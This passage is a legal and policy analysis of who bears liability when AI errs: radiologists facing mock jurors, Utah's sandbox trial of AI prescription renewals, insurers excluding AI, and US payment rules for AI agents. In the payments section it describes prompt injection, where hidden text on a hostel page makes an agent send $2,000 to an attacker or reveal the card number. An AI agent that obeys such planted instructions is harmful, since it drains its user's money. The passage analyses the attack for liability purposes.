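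The family can also sue the hospital, as the doctor's employer or, in many states, for its own carelessness in choosing the software or staffing the ward. Even so, in a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's error, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### What mock jurors do

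Legal scholars used to worry that doctors would reject good but unusual AI advice because departing from standard care invites a lawsuit. In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues tested this on a nationally representative sample of US adults and included 1,356 of them in the final analysis. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a non-standard one (4,500 mg), and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, and a higher score meant less blame.

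Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, and have no malpractice juries. The average ratings were:

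| AI advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

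In all four groups, the doctor who rejected standard advice received the lowest rating. Rejecting non-standard advice gave a doctor little or no protection, even though it meant providing the standard treatment. In 2020, Americans rated this doctor slightly below the one who accepted the non-standard dose. By 2023, that difference was no longer statistically significant.

The American penalty for rejecting standard advice also shrank, from 1.90 points to 0.71. The pattern persisted, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the drop seems just as important. It might reflect a public more used to AI mistakes, or only differences in the samples and wording.

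The radiology experiments concern a more common kind of lawsuit, over a missed finding. Jurors are hard on radiologists even without AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once jurors can see an abnormality that someone has pointed out, it is difficult to persuade them to excuse the expert who missed it.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two such cases, one about a brain bleed and one about an abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that just over 56% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case when no AI was involved. The figure was 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it but the radiologist had not.

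Telling participants how often the AI was wrong helped the radiologist. When the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from half of participants to a third once they knew how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. A defence lawyer would therefore want the software's error rates in evidence, which is another reason for a hospital to insist on getting them from the developer.

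Software that reads scans fails the first criterion for the exemption, so the radiologists in these experiments were using a regulated device. The experiments are therefore evidence about how jurors generally treat a clinician who uses software, but they do not test the exemption. They also leave out opposing experts and jury deliberation. Most malpractice claims settle, although the likely verdict affects the settlement amount.

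### Blame without control

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. A clinician may follow bad advice, or overlook a problem because no alert appeared. The objection to relying on a human reviewer is that automation bias and lack of time make the review nominal. The doctor signs off on advice she had no real chance to assess, and then takes the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person protects the technology by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact.

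Cooley points out that the FDA cites only one paper, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias, and that doctors routinely make urgent decisions. The first criticism is fair, but better evidence exists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%.

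Explanations may not help much either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that a deliberately biased model cut clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to about 62%. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce this drop. The plain-language account that the FDA recommends might work better than highlighted X-rays, but the result still casts doubt on a rule that depends on clinicians reviewing the basis of the advice.

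The reply is that someone has to stay attentive, and a doctor who could lose a lawsuit has a strong reason to. If she were immune, it might be that nobody treating the patient would have a reason to question the software. The mammography results give this some support, since experienced readers rejected many of the wrong suggestions. But nobody in that study faced a lawsuit, so the results cannot show whether the threat of one makes people more careful.

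The juror experiments suggest that the threat of liability may push doctors to agree with software even when it is wrong. If a radiologist who misses a bleed loses her case 50% of the time when the software agreed with her and nearly 75% when it did not, agreeing with it is often her safest course. That is good for patients when the AI has caught a real bleed, but it leads to more unnecessary tests when the AI is wrong. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about their legal position if, say, a tool flagged a patient as a suicide risk and they disagreed.

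Bernstein's group has since found that people are less likely to blame a radiologist who also reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed an abnormality that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% for one who read it both before and after, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that the single read may look like passive deference to the machine.

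Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer should also reduce automation bias, although this experiment measured only blame. So liability can reward real attention, as long as the doctor can show she reached her own view first. But reading every scan twice takes longer, and the hospital usually decides how many scans a radiologist must read in a day. When the workload leaves no time for a second read, a claim against the hospital puts more of the blame on the party that controlled the workload.

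## Utah's trial of prescription renewals by an AI agent

If no clinician checks medical software's decisions, an injured patient can't sue over a careless check, and the company that makes the software becomes the obvious defendant. IDx, a start-up in Iowa, accepted this early on. Its IDx-DR system screens people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software determines, without a doctor reading the photographs, whether she should see an eye specialist or come back in a year.

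The FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, through the De Novo route in April 2018, after a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, compared its results with those of an independent reading centre. The software detected 87.2% of patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not, against minimums of 85% and 82.5% set in advance. These figures are old and are little guide to what current systems can do, but they show that the FDA was willing to authorise a system that missed about one in eight patients with more than mild disease.

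The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for wrong results when a clinic uses the system as labelled. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, made this its general policy in 2019, saying that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and must accept it. The AMA has an interest in moving liability away from doctors, but a family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph can't catch the software's mistake. The policy isn't law, so a developer takes on this liability only if it agrees to or a court imposes it.

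### What a regulatory sandbox suspends

In January 2026 the start-up Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in Utah with what its proposal calls a "multi-agent AI system". The system interviews the patient, decides whether a renewal is appropriate and, in the later phases of the trial, sends it directly to the pharmacy. Doing this without special permission would be practising medicine without a licence.

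The permission came from a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator suspends a rule for one company, for a limited time and on conditions, to learn whether the rule should change. Britain's financial regulator popularised the idea in 2016. Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a sandbox for AI in any regulated field. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that enforces a rule, here the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign any waiver. A waiver's first term can last at most 12 months. Arizona, Delaware and Texas also have sandboxes, and Hooper Lundy, a health law firm, expects similar disputes there over who oversees clinical AI.

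Medical licensing is a control rule because it aims to prevent harm by keeping unqualified people from prescribing. The sandbox suspends that rule but not the rules on compensation, so a patient depends more than usual on the safeguards in the agreement and on her right to sue.

### The agreement with Doctronic

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The Division agrees not to take enforcement action for unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms, but this covers only renewals carried out as the company's proposal describes, not its other services.

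The Division also agrees not to discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber, provided the doctor does not deal directly with the patient or another provider. This is hard to reconcile with the office's public FAQ, which says that a physician's name appears on every refill, "so there is an accountable practitioner behind every order", and that the licensing standards for these professionals are unchanged. Once the AI can send renewals by itself, the named doctor may not have seen the order before it reached the pharmacy, and the state has promised not to discipline her for that. A patient could still sue her. The promise probably doesn't cover a doctor who reviews a renewal carelessly, because she has done more than serve as the named prescriber.

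Two clauses in the agreement preserve whatever claims the law already allows people harmed by the AI to bring, but they do not create new claims or say what standard the software must meet. It is unsettled whether a court would hold Doctronic's software to a doctor's standard of care or treat it as a product. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, called the contract murky on the company's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Utah's statute allows a sandbox agreement to include restitution for users, as JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance* explains, but this one has no such provision.

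Doctronic's own terms of service undercut the clauses. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written four months after the launch, the terms said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied any doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A court might have refused to enforce these terms, as California's Supreme Court did with a hospital's waiver of liability for negligence in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963). But a patient who read them could easily have concluded that a claim was pointless. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals, and its FAQ now says that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

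Doctronic must indemnify the office and the Division, which means covering any claims or losses they face because of the trial. This protects the state only to the extent that the company can pay, and it does not protect patients.

Doctronic must report every month on how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what users complained about, and include a random sample of cases. It must also report any bad outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". This is a weak way to find injuries, because a patient who ends up in hospital has no particular reason to tell the company that renewed her prescription. Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, so the state can stop the trial without proving a breach or waiting for an injury. The company's protection ends once notice is given.

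### How the agent renews a prescription

The patient first proves her identity through an outside verification service and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks that the names match, then searches Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks whether the drug is working, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes, and whether her health has changed. It can then approve a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose. Anything complex or contradictory goes to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point.

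The AI may renew only drugs on a closed list of about 190, which excludes controlled substances and injectables. The list is a strong control because it applies however badly the AI misjudges a patient, but the drugs on it have to be chosen well. Clinical experts trimmed the list before launch, yet it still included flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, both of which the state later removed. The memorandum says the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That seems inconsistent with its proposal that Doctronic should have current laboratory results on file before it keeps renewing apixaban, a blood thinner, and a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

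A dispensing record shows what a pharmacy handed over, but doesn't reliably show test results or a doctor's decision to stop a drug. Suppose a hospital finds that chlorthalidone has lowered a woman's potassium to a dangerous level and tells her to stop taking it. If she misunderstands and asks Doctronic for more, the old prescription may still look active. The AI would have to find out from her answers that the drug was stopped, and she may have no symptoms to report.

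The office considered requiring access to the patient's full medical record. It chose a softer rule, under which Doctronic must recommend sharing the record or booking a free video appointment, and must note the reason if a patient declines both. The office argued that requiring the record would be most likely to disadvantage the roughly 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider, and that doctors and pharmacists often renew drugs on equally limited information. One estimate also links missed medication to 125,000 American deaths a year. This is a reasonable case, but the comparison with pharmacists is weaker than it looks. The emergency refills that Utah lets pharmacists give without the prescriber's approval are a stopgap, whereas Doctronic is meant for the regular management of long-term illness. The memorandum itself acknowledges that a patient's history matters most in long-term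 illness.

The original plan reduced human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor would approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI would send renewals directly and a doctor would review each one afterwards. After that, doctors would check 5–10% a month. The trial covers 190 drugs, so 250 renewals would average little more than one per drug, and the first phase could have ended without any renewals for many of them. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medications, plus the office's approval, before that group can move to the second phase.

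### The first five months

The state published its first results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate.

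Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals. The first doctor would accept 655 of them and question 65. The second would agree with the AI on 43 of those 65. Neither doctor would have approved the remaining 22 without more information. The AI would pass the other 280 requests to a doctor, who would find about 87 of these referrals overcautious.

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because only cases where the first doctor disagreed went to a second, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second doctor might well have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first one accepted. The 91% figure is the better measure, and it may not be bad, since doctors also disagree with each other. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed among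 themselves.

However, the reviewers worked for Doctronic and relied on information that the AI had gathered, which made it harder to notice any question it had failed to ask. Automation bias could also have made them more likely to agree with the AI. IDx-DR's results, by contrast, had to match those of an independent reading centre. Utah has since begun an independent evaluation of Doctronic, which should be more informative than a few more months of the company's own figures.

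The sample was small as well. If 250 renewals produced no serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, which would be alarming for routine renewals. This estimate uses the rule of three, which puts the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval at roughly 3/n when there are no events in n cases. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reported serious incidents, and disagreements that posed at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found potential vulnerabilities. A person still approved every renewal, so the results cannot show what happens without that approval.

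Doctronic also promoted a finding that its treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of cases. That finding came from an earlier study of 500 urgent-care video visits. Planning urgent-care treatment is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another 90 days.

### The medical board and the state

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the trial's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill is a clinical decision, because the doctor has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and assess whether the treatment still works. Without these checks, patients may stay on outdated treatment for years. The American College of Physicians also objected to AI approving renewals without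 a doctor reviewing them at the time and taking responsibility for them.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that medical professionals had vetted the plan, that the board's role was advisory, and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That review is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't answer the board's main objection, which was to the renewals without a doctor that begin in the second phase.

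The two sides have since set up a joint working group. Doctronic was still in the first phase seven months after the launch, but *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The trial's term ran to October 2026, and the office says that any continuation would require a separate decision.

In October, Utah added three more health pilots to its sandbox, which could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). One of them, run by Nolla Health, goes beyond renewals and lets an AI diagnose mild acne and issue a first prescription for a cream or gel. The conditions are stricter than Doctronic's were at the start. Two independent doctors must approve every prescription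 in the first stage, and the company can apply to move to the next stage only if doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time. Nolla must report a severe injury within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full human review.

### Whether the FDA has a say

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Software that decides on treatment without a clinician reviewing the basis for its decision doesn't fit the exemption for clinical decision support, so Doctronic looks much like a medical device once it sends renewals by itself. The counterargument is that renewing a prescription is the practice of medicine, which states regulate and the FDA generally leaves alone. Federal drug law also requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer the drug. The physician's name on each renewal may formally satisfy that requirement, but a court could question whether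 someone who never saw the order prescribed the drug.

The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. That leaves the legal question open, and the agency could still decide to intervene later. The FDA's inaction also helps injured patients, because Doctronic, like the developers of exempt software, would find it hard to argue that federal law preempts their claims.

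### Who insures the agent

Suing a start-up achieves little if it has no money to pay damages. The signed agreement requires only that Doctronic have the "financial resources" to deploy its technology responsibly. The FAQ more specifically requires companies either to carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI or to insure themselves. Politico reported at the launch that Doctronic had bought such a policy, and that the policy held the AI to the same level of responsibility as a doctor.

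A malpractice policy pays for the defence and any damages, up to a limit, when a patient brings a claim over professional care. An ordinary policy covers the clinicians it names and the organisation they work for, so an insurer could dispute a claim over a decision that no clinician made. Wording that explicitly covers the AI agent's decisions removes that argument, but the patient still has to win the claim against the company or the doctor.

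Most American malpractice policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If a company closes after a one-year trial and a patient discovers the harm two years later, the claim may not be covered unless someone paid to extend the cover. The FAQ gives no minimum amount of cover and no rule about late claims. Self-insurance is weaker still, because the company only promises to pay out of its own funds.

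Other insurers have been moving to exclude AI from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, effective January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also sought regulators' permission to exclude AI losses, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions.

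Insurers worry mainly about many losses happening at once. A doctor who overlooks a drug interaction usually harms one patient, and an insurer can spread that cost over thousands of doctors who didn't make that mistake. An AI that overlooks the same interaction may do so for every patient who takes both drugs. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an agent's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once.

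General liability policies usually don't cover malpractice, which is insured separately, so the new exclusions may matter less to Doctronic than to a clinic or pharmacy that adopts a similar agent. The clinic or pharmacy's malpractice policy may cover only what its clinicians do, while its other policies exclude what the AI does. A patient harmed by a renewal that nobody reviewed would then have to collect from the business's own assets.

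## US rules on unauthorised bank and card payments

A customer who finds a wrong payment can usually ask her bank for a refund instead of looking for a defendant who can pay. In the United States, the main statute for bank accounts is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, implements it through Regulation E, which covers debit cards, cash machines and most other electronic payments from a consumer's account. Customers lose very little under these rules if the payment was "unauthorised". It is much less clear whether a payment by the customer's own agent can be unauthorised.

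### The $50 and $500 limits

Under 12 CFR 1005.2(m), a transfer is unauthorised when someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer "receives no benefit" from it, such as when a thief spends money with a stolen debit card. The CFPB's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, adds transfers made by someone who got the card or password from the customer through fraud or robbery.

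How much a customer pays for unauthorised transfers depends on how quickly she reports the loss or theft of an "access device", which means a card, code or other means of getting into the account. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, she pays at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning about the loss or theft, and at most $500 if she takes longer. If she reports late, the bank adds up to $50 of the unauthorised transfers made in those two days to any made between then and her report. It can include the later transfers only if it shows that a report within the two days would have prevented them.

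The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* gives an example in which the timing of the thefts changes how much the customer pays. A thief steals a card on Monday, and the customer finds out the same day but doesn't tell the bank until Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, she pays $50 of the first amount and $450 of the second, which brings her to the $500 limit. If he takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, she pays only $150.

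A second deadline runs from the bank statement. If a statement shows an unauthorised transfer and the customer doesn't report it within 60 days after the bank sends the statement, her liability is unlimited for transfers made after the 60 days and before she reports, provided the bank shows that a report would have stopped them. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, describes a case in which a customer ignores a January statement showing $700 of theft, loses another $400 in April, and pays $900 of the $1,100. The $50 and $500 tiers don't apply when a thief needs no access device, for example because he debits the account using only its number. The customer then pays nothing if she reports within the 60 days.

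A customer's carelessness does not raise her liability. If she writes her PIN on her card, she still pays no more than $50 as long as she reports the theft in time, and the bank can't set a higher limit by contract. This gives her a strong reason to report quickly and the bank a strong reason to invest in security, which it can improve far more easily than she can. Customers often don't pay even the $50, because the card networks generally promise them zero liability, with some exclusions.

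### Proof and deadlines

The U.S. Code's *§ 1693g. Consumer liability* also requires the bank to prove that the customer authorised the transfer or, if she did not, that it has met the conditions for charging her part of the loss. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the customer gets her money back.

*Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) sets out the timetable. The customer has 60 days from the statement to report an error, by phone or in writing. The bank must start investigating promptly and can't require her to file a police report or dispute the charge with the merchant first. It has 10 business days to finish, or up to 45 calendar days if it provisionally credits her account, holding back at most $50, and lets her use the money. The 45-day limit is extended to 90 days for debit card purchases, payments initiated abroad and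 new accounts. Once the bank finds an error, it has one business day to correct it.

These procedures cost the bank money even when the customer turns out to be wrong, which matters for the argument over agents.

### Handing over the card

Suppose a woman gives her brother her debit card and asks him to withdraw $200, and he withdraws $2,000. The definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer "furnished" the access device, unless she has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Under the CFPB commentary, the customer is "fully liable" if such a person exceeds the authority given. She therefore bears the whole $1,800 loss, although her liability could have been limited to $50 if a stranger had stolen the card.

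The exception makes sense when an account holder gives her brother access. She chose him and knows roughly how reliable he is, and the bank has no way to find out what she told him. The exception also prevents a fairly easy fraud, in which two relatives empty an account and then claim a refund.

Someone who gives an LLM agent her bank login or debit card number has probably also furnished an access device. Software isn't a "person" under Regulation E, which defines the term as a human being or an organisation, so the exception for furnished devices may not cover the agent itself. But this doesn't help her much, because only a person other than the customer can initiate an unauthorised transfer. If the agent is merely her tool, she initiated the payment herself. If the company that runs the agent initiated it, the exception applies because she furnished the access device to that company. Either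 way, the bank owes her nothing for an ordinary mistake by the agent.

Her power to withdraw authority also gives her limited protection. She has to notify the bank, so switching off the agent or cancelling her subscription may not be enough. And most people would give notice only after the first bad payment, for which they would remain liable.

Oddly, this means a customer who writes her PIN on her card and leaves it on a bus pays $50, while one who sets a $200 limit on a reputable agent could lose $2,000.

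### Credit cards and business transfers

Credit cards come under a different statute, the Truth in Lending Act, and its Regulation Z. Again, the cardholder pays at most $50 for unauthorised use, and the issuer must prove authorisation. But a charge counts as authorised if the person who made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority depends on what the cardholder led the other party to believe, so a merchant who sees a valid card and a plausible order may be entitled to payment even if the agent exceeded its instructions. A charge also counts as unauthorised only if the cardholder received no benefit from it. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) cites *Citibank v. Gifesman* (2001), in which a man received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. A Connecticut appeals court held that he could not claim unauthorised use, even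 if a stranger had made the charges.

Regulation Z, unlike Regulation E, makes up for this by letting a cardholder dispute a charge for goods or services that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. According to the CFPB, she doesn't have to approach the merchant first. This remedy applies regardless of who authorised the purchase, but it doesn't cover complaints about the quality of something she has accepted. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss, because the issuer takes the money back through the card network (a chargeback).

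Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, governs transfers from business accounts. Neither regulation applies to them. As Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains, the bank and the business can agree in advance on a security procedure, such as a code plus a call to a second employee. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment order generally binds the business even if nobody there authorised it. The business can still avoid the loss by proving that the order did not come from someone it had entrusted with payments, or from someone who got in through its own systems, but this is hard when its own agent sent the order.

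Courts disagree about which of these rules covers consumers who send wire transfers online. In *New York v. Citibank*, a federal court in New York held that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act may cover some of these transfers, whereas a California court in *Jung v. Discover Bank* dismissed a claim over a $110,000 wire, according to Manatt's *Federal Courts Split on Whether the Electronic Funds Transfer Act Applies*. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, scheduled argument in the Citibank case for April 2026, according to Adams and Reese's *Does Regulation E Apply to Consumer Online Wire Transfers*. If Citibank's position prevails, users will lose the $50 limit on their liability when an agent sends a wire instead of using a debit card.

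### A $200 limit and a $2,000 loss

Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $200 on a ten-night hostel stay, and $2,000 leaves her account. Her rights against the bank or card issuer depend on what went wrong and how the agent paid. The last column assumes the user is a business whose agent sent a bank transfer.

| What went wrong | Consumer bank account or debit card | Consumer credit card | Business bank transfer |
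|---|---|---|---|
| A thief stole the login or card details | She pays $50 at most if she reports in time | She pays $50 at most | The business usually pays if the bank followed the agreed procedure |
| The agent misread the instruction | She pays $2,000 | She probably pays, unless she can dispute the booking as not accepted or not as agreed | The business pays |
| Text on a web page hijacked the agent | Unsettled | Unsettled, but she has better arguments | The business usually pays |

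If the user reports the theft of her login within two business days of learning about it, the bank returns $1,950. If she knows about the theft but delays reporting it, and the thief takes the money on the third business day, she could pay $500. The result should be the same if the thief stole the login from the company that runs the agent, because she gave it to the company and not to the thief.

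In the second case, the user meant $200 for the whole stay, but the agent read it as $200 a night. She never agreed to spend $2,000, so the agent lacked actual authority for most of it. But she furnished the access device, so the exception applies and the bank can refuse a refund. She might argue that this was an "incorrect" transfer, which Regulation E lists as a separate kind of error, but this will probably fail because the bank sent the amount it was told to send to the right payee.

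With a credit card, she could promptly refuse the booking and dispute the charge as one for a service she did not accept. The hostel would reply that it agreed to provide ten nights and is ready to do so. Contract law also supports the hostel, because under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. She might win if the hostel's terms allow cancellation, but she shouldn't count on it if the booking was non-refundable.

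The third case is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. A page listing cheap hostels might contain an instruction to send a $2,000 deposit to the attacker's account. The agent treats the instruction as part of its task and pays.

The user can argue that the attacker initiated this transfer, that he had no authority, and that she got nothing from it. The closest cases involve criminals who take over a victim's computer with remote-access software. A federal court in South Carolina let a customer's claim over 13 transfers made this way go ahead, according to Texas Bankers Association's *EFTA Claim on Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers Survives Motion to Dismiss*. In January 2026 a federal court in Maine dismissed only part of a claim by a woman whom a fraudster had persuaded to install such software, according to Orrick's *District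 court narrows consumer's fraud claims against credit union* (2026). These early rulings decided only whether the claims could continue, so neither establishes that the bank or credit union had to pay.

The bank will compare the agent to the brother whose sister gave him her card. If a swindler tricks him into using it to pay for a fake holiday, he still made the payment himself, whereas in the remote-access cases the criminal operated the account. This argument is good where the hijacked agent sends the money, but much weaker where the hidden text makes the agent reveal the card number and the attacker then uses it, because the user never furnished the card to the attacker. Two attacks that look almost identical to the victim could therefore have different results. The United States has no general rule like the UK's, which requires banks to refund many people who were tricked into making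 a payment themselves.

The user's position is better if the hijacked agent paid by credit card. An attacker who planted the instructions can't claim that the user led him to believe the agent had authority. If he posed as a hostel and provided no room, she can also argue that he did not deliver the service as agreed. Her case is harder if he made the agent buy a laptop from an honest shop and send it to him, because the shop had no reason to doubt the order. She can still argue that she never received the laptop, but the shop will say it delivered to the address on the order.

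An agent that can choose how to pay may therefore also determine which protections its user has. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents seeking lower fees may use new cryptocurrency-based systems, where Regulation E may not apply. If it doesn't, a user could lose a refund of $1,950 after saving a dollar in fees.

### The dispute over who should pay

The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, published a paper after a two-day symposium in autumn 2025 with banks, card networks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. In it, the association warns that customers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, but calls the exception's application to AI "unclear, at best". The exception saves banks from paying refunds, but customers who lose $2,000 will complain to the bank anyway, and may stop using agents. The association would prefer the industry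 to write its own network rules and thinks immediate legislation is unlikely.

The law firm Goodwin is more confident and considers the position between customers and banks "largely settled". In its view, a user who shares her login or card number is liable for the resulting payments, whether a person or an AI agent makes them, unless she has already told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. The text of the rule strongly supports this view when an agent misreads an instruction. But "largely settled" is too strong when an agent is hijacked, because the remote-access cases give the user a serious argument against liability.

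In *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (2026), a lawyer who writes for banks, expects the opposite trend and says agents could "dramatically increase bank liability". Lande imagines an agent that buys 260 chicken nuggets with a customer's debit card. The customer might argue that the transfer was incorrect, or that someone fraudulently induced her to hand over the card by promising that the agent would never do such a thing. The second argument requires actual deception, so it fails if the company honestly overestimated its product. The customer must also have received no benefit, which may be hard to show if she ate the food.

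Even so, Lande may be right that banks will pay more. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised a payment, and one made by an agent may look the same as one made by the customer or a thief. If the customer says she doesn't recognise a payment, the bank has to find out whether an agent made it and whether she gave that agent her details. For a $40 order of nuggets, a refund will often be cheaper than an investigation. The Consumer Bankers Association also worries that one fault in a popular agent could cause thousands of disputes at once, like the correlated losses that concern insurers.

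A third view is that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. A New York enforcement attorney took this position at a November 2026 conference held by The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026).

Making the provider liable is the most attractive rule for misread instructions. The exception for handed-over cards is based on the assumption that a customer can judge the person she trusts with her card. But neither she nor the bank can test an agent across thousands of purchases. The provider can, and it can spread the cost of mistakes across all its users. Liability would also give the provider a reason to have the agent check with the customer before making an unusual payment.

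The main difficulty is deciding when an agent has exceeded its instructions. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the passenger has to clear customs and check her bags again. The ticket meets every condition she set but is practically useless. She and the provider will disagree about whether a usable connection was too obvious a condition to need stating. Some users will also blame the agent for purchases they merely regret. A workable rule would need a reliable record of the instruction, and perhaps a presumption against a provider that failed to keep one.

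A user who wants to recover the $1,800 from the provider must now rely mostly on contract and agency law. California's AB 316 would stop the provider from using the agent's autonomy as a defence, but the user would still have to show that the provider broke its promises or was otherwise at fault. Few people would pay a lawyer to recover $1,800. Participants in the bankers' symposium also doubted that many customers could bring small claims, because online services commonly use arbitration clauses that prevent class actions.

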